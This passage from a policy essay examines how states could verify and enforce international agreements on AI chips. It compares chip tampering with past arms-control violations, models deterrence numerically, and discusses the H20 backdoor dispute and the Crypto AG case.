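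Petrie and colleagues (2024) have proposed a response that doesn't depend on a political decision. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a secure processor to an AI chip to enforce agreed rules, for example by controlling which other chips it can work with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. This removes the gain from cheating without relying on reputation or retaliation. Iklé doubted that injured governments would follow through on their threats, but with FlexHEG, Borland's government wouldn't have to do anything.

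False alarms would be a serious drawback because they reduce the value of complying in Lippitz and Strait's inequality. An honest company that lost expensive chips to a faulty sensor would want less sensitive sensors. A ruined chip might also be poor evidence of tampering, because an accident and an attack could leave similar damage. A state with its own chip factories could try to make chips without the enclosure, so inspectors would still need to watch the factories.

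### Radars, laboratories, missiles and chips

The earlier violations suggest which features of chip tampering would help an accuser and which would help the violator.

| Case | Visibility | Attribution | Possibility of repair | Available linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites could photograph it | Clear, because only a government could build it | Demolition, which satellites could confirm | START, which Moscow badly wanted |
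| Soviet biological weapons | Laboratories looked civilian, and a defector provided the best evidence | Disputed until 1989 | Closure, which nobody could confirm from outside | START, but Washington did not use it |
| 9M729 missile | American intelligence saw the tests, but the public saw almost nothing for years | Clear once Russia acknowledged the missile | Destruction, which would have been hard to confirm without inspectors | New START, but Washington did not use it |
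| Chip tampering | Inspectors could see it from inside a data centre, but satellites could not | Possibly a firm, an official or a government | Easy for seals and missing chips, but very hard for a model already trained | Trade, minerals and chip sales, which are already part of other disputes |

Chip tampering most closely resembles the biological weapons programme, because both can be carried out in ordinary-looking buildings with equipment that has lawful uses. Attribution may be even harder, since private companies own most AI chips.

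The most important difference from Krasnoyarsk may be that chip tampering is harder to undo. Demolishing the radar undid that violation. Arland could return its missing chips and replace every seal, but it would still have any AI model it had trained on the chips, because a model is a set of numbers that people can copy and hide. If the training took a month and Borland needed three months to establish what had happened, Arland would already have the main benefit of the violation.

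Washington and Beijing have a lot to withhold from each other. In November 2026, their trade truce was due to expire in January, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to end, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry had also threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions.

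But they are already using this leverage in other quarrels, so they would have less of it left to enforce an agreement on chips. Chip sales also give Washington less leverage than START gave Reagan. The H200 is the best chip that China may buy from Nvidia under licence, and AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of them. Threatening to stop those sales would therefore put little pressure on China.

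### A state that defeats the checks on its own chips

Suppose Borland's inspectors find 1,200 chips missing from Arland's largest data centre, with forged seals on the empty racks. Three weeks later, an engineer gives a newspaper what looks like a ministry order to move them. Arland calls the order a forgery and blames a contractor for the missing chips.

Borland's government knew about the chips before the newspaper did, so publication would not greatly increase its distrust, but it would strengthen Borland's case for stricter inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors start with constant physical access to the chips while the coalition develops tamper-resistant devices that would allow fewer inspections and freer use of the chips. Borland would probably refuse for years to rely on such devices in Arland. Arland would then have to keep foreign inspectors in its server halls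 and accept tighter limits on its AI work. This is a reputational cost, similar to the stricter terms that Mattes found in alliances between equals. Arland could avoid it only by giving up the agreement, which might suit it if it had signed reluctantly.

How third parties reacted would depend on what they thought the agreement was for. Corland rents computing time in Arland, and 1,200 missing chips don't make that service less reliable. If the agreement only kept two rivals level, Corland has lost nothing, and Downs and Jones would expect it to carry on as before. If the agreement was supposed to stop anyone from building an AI system that could endanger everybody, Corland and Arland's allies would be victims too, and the allies would find this harder to excuse than 20 extra missile launchers aimed at Borland.

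Uncertainty about who gave the order makes a large difference to deterrence. In the earlier example, cheating gained Arland 0.4 if Borland did nothing, and Borland caught nine evasions in ten, so lost trust alone had to cost Arland more than 0.44 to deter it. Now suppose that outsiders blame the government in only half of the exposed cases, and that Arland loses no trust in the others. The loss would then have to exceed

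0.4 / (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.89

which is more than the 0.6 that compliance was worth to Arland. If Borland also restores the old balance, the required loss is much smaller, but it still doubles from about 0.045 to 0.09. The leaked order would therefore help Borland more than another hundred broken seals, provided that people believed it.

This assumes that Borland publishes what it knows. It might instead ask privately for the chips back, as Carnegie and Carson's model would predict if Borland feared that other countries would start hiding their own chips.

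### Beijing's questions about the H20

A supplier state can also tamper with chips before it sells them. China raised this suspicion on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for sale in China under American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider spy on or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and Beijing published no evidence of one.

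Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before a new American licence requirement stopped the sales. Washington agreed in July to grant licences, but in August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia told some of its suppliers to stop work on the chip. In the quarter that ended in October, it sold only about $50 million worth.

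Suspicion was only one reason for this. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the regulator's questions gave it a respectable argument for that. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also annoyed Chinese officials in July by saying the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip. China was later reluctant to order the more powerful H200, which suggests that its motives went beyond doubts about a single model. Bessent attributes the lack of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips.

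The suspicion doesn't seem to have spread to other countries. Nvidia's total revenue reached a record $57 billion in the quarter when H20 sales almost disappeared. Mercer would expect a rival to believe the worst and friendly customers to ignore the charge, but those customers may have ignored it because there was no evidence. The dispute shows that a government needs little proof to reject a supplier if it can tell its companies what to buy and has other reasons to switch. It is weaker evidence of what customers elsewhere would do if somebody found a real backdoor.

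### A supplier that alters the chips it sells

Suppose a university laboratory in Corland finds an undeclared feature in Arland's chips that lets someone switch them off from abroad. This would be much easier to confirm than a claim that chips were missing in Arland, because laboratories in any country that had bought the chips could look for the same feature. Arland might say the feature was a forgotten testing tool or an ordinary design mistake, and both happen. The manufacturer might also have added it without the government's knowledge. Investigators would therefore want to know which customers had received the altered chips. If only certain foreign governments had received them, a mistake would be hard to believe, and a state would have a more obvious motive than a company.

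The tampering would directly harm Arland's customers, including some of its allies, so Mercer's reason for expecting allies to be lenient would no longer apply. The breach would also be relevant to their later dealings with Arland, because Arland would be just as tempted to keep a hidden switch in the next generation of chips.

The discovery could also damage the system of governed chips. Those chips might openly contain features that report their location or limit their use, and buyers would accept them only if they believed the features did nothing else. A hidden switch would give buyers reason to doubt the declared features too. Nvidia's security chief argued in August 2025 against putting any backdoor or kill switch in chips, partly because it would undermine trust in American technology. Later that month, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers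 in some shipments of AI servers to see whether anyone diverted them to China. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, but that might do little to reassure buyers.

The closest precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made coding machines for governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the arrangement but voiced his suspicions after his release. According to a 2020 Washington Post investigation, at least half a dozen countries then grew suspicious and suspended or cancelled their contracts, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia. But Iran resumed buying almost immediately, and the CIA kept the company going until 2018, even though the operation depended entirely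 on customers' trust.

A chipmaker that knew about such tampering would have a strong reason to oppose it. In May 2014, after a published photograph showed American intelligence staff opening a box of Cisco network equipment, Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such conduct would undermine confidence in the industry. Phelan expected states to protect their reputations only when someone at home would gain directly, as an exporter with many foreign customers would. In the first scenario, by contrast, a company that owned the data centre might profit from the forbidden training.

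Customers might also keep buying because they had no good alternative. Suppose Corland's budget buys 100 units of computing a year with Arland's chips and 60 with a rival's. After the discovery, Corland thinks there is a 5% chance each year that Arland will switch the chips off, which would cost it the equivalent of 500 units. Its expected loss from staying with Arland is

0.05 × 500 = 25 units

whereas changing supplier would cost it 40. Corland would complain and keep buying. If the rival's chips later improved so that the same budget bought 80 units, changing would cost only 20, and Corland would leave. A dominant supplier might therefore lose few customers in the year of the scandal and many more once a competitor caught up. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind American ones. If he is right, most buyers of American chips would have little choice for some time, even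 if they no longer trusted them.
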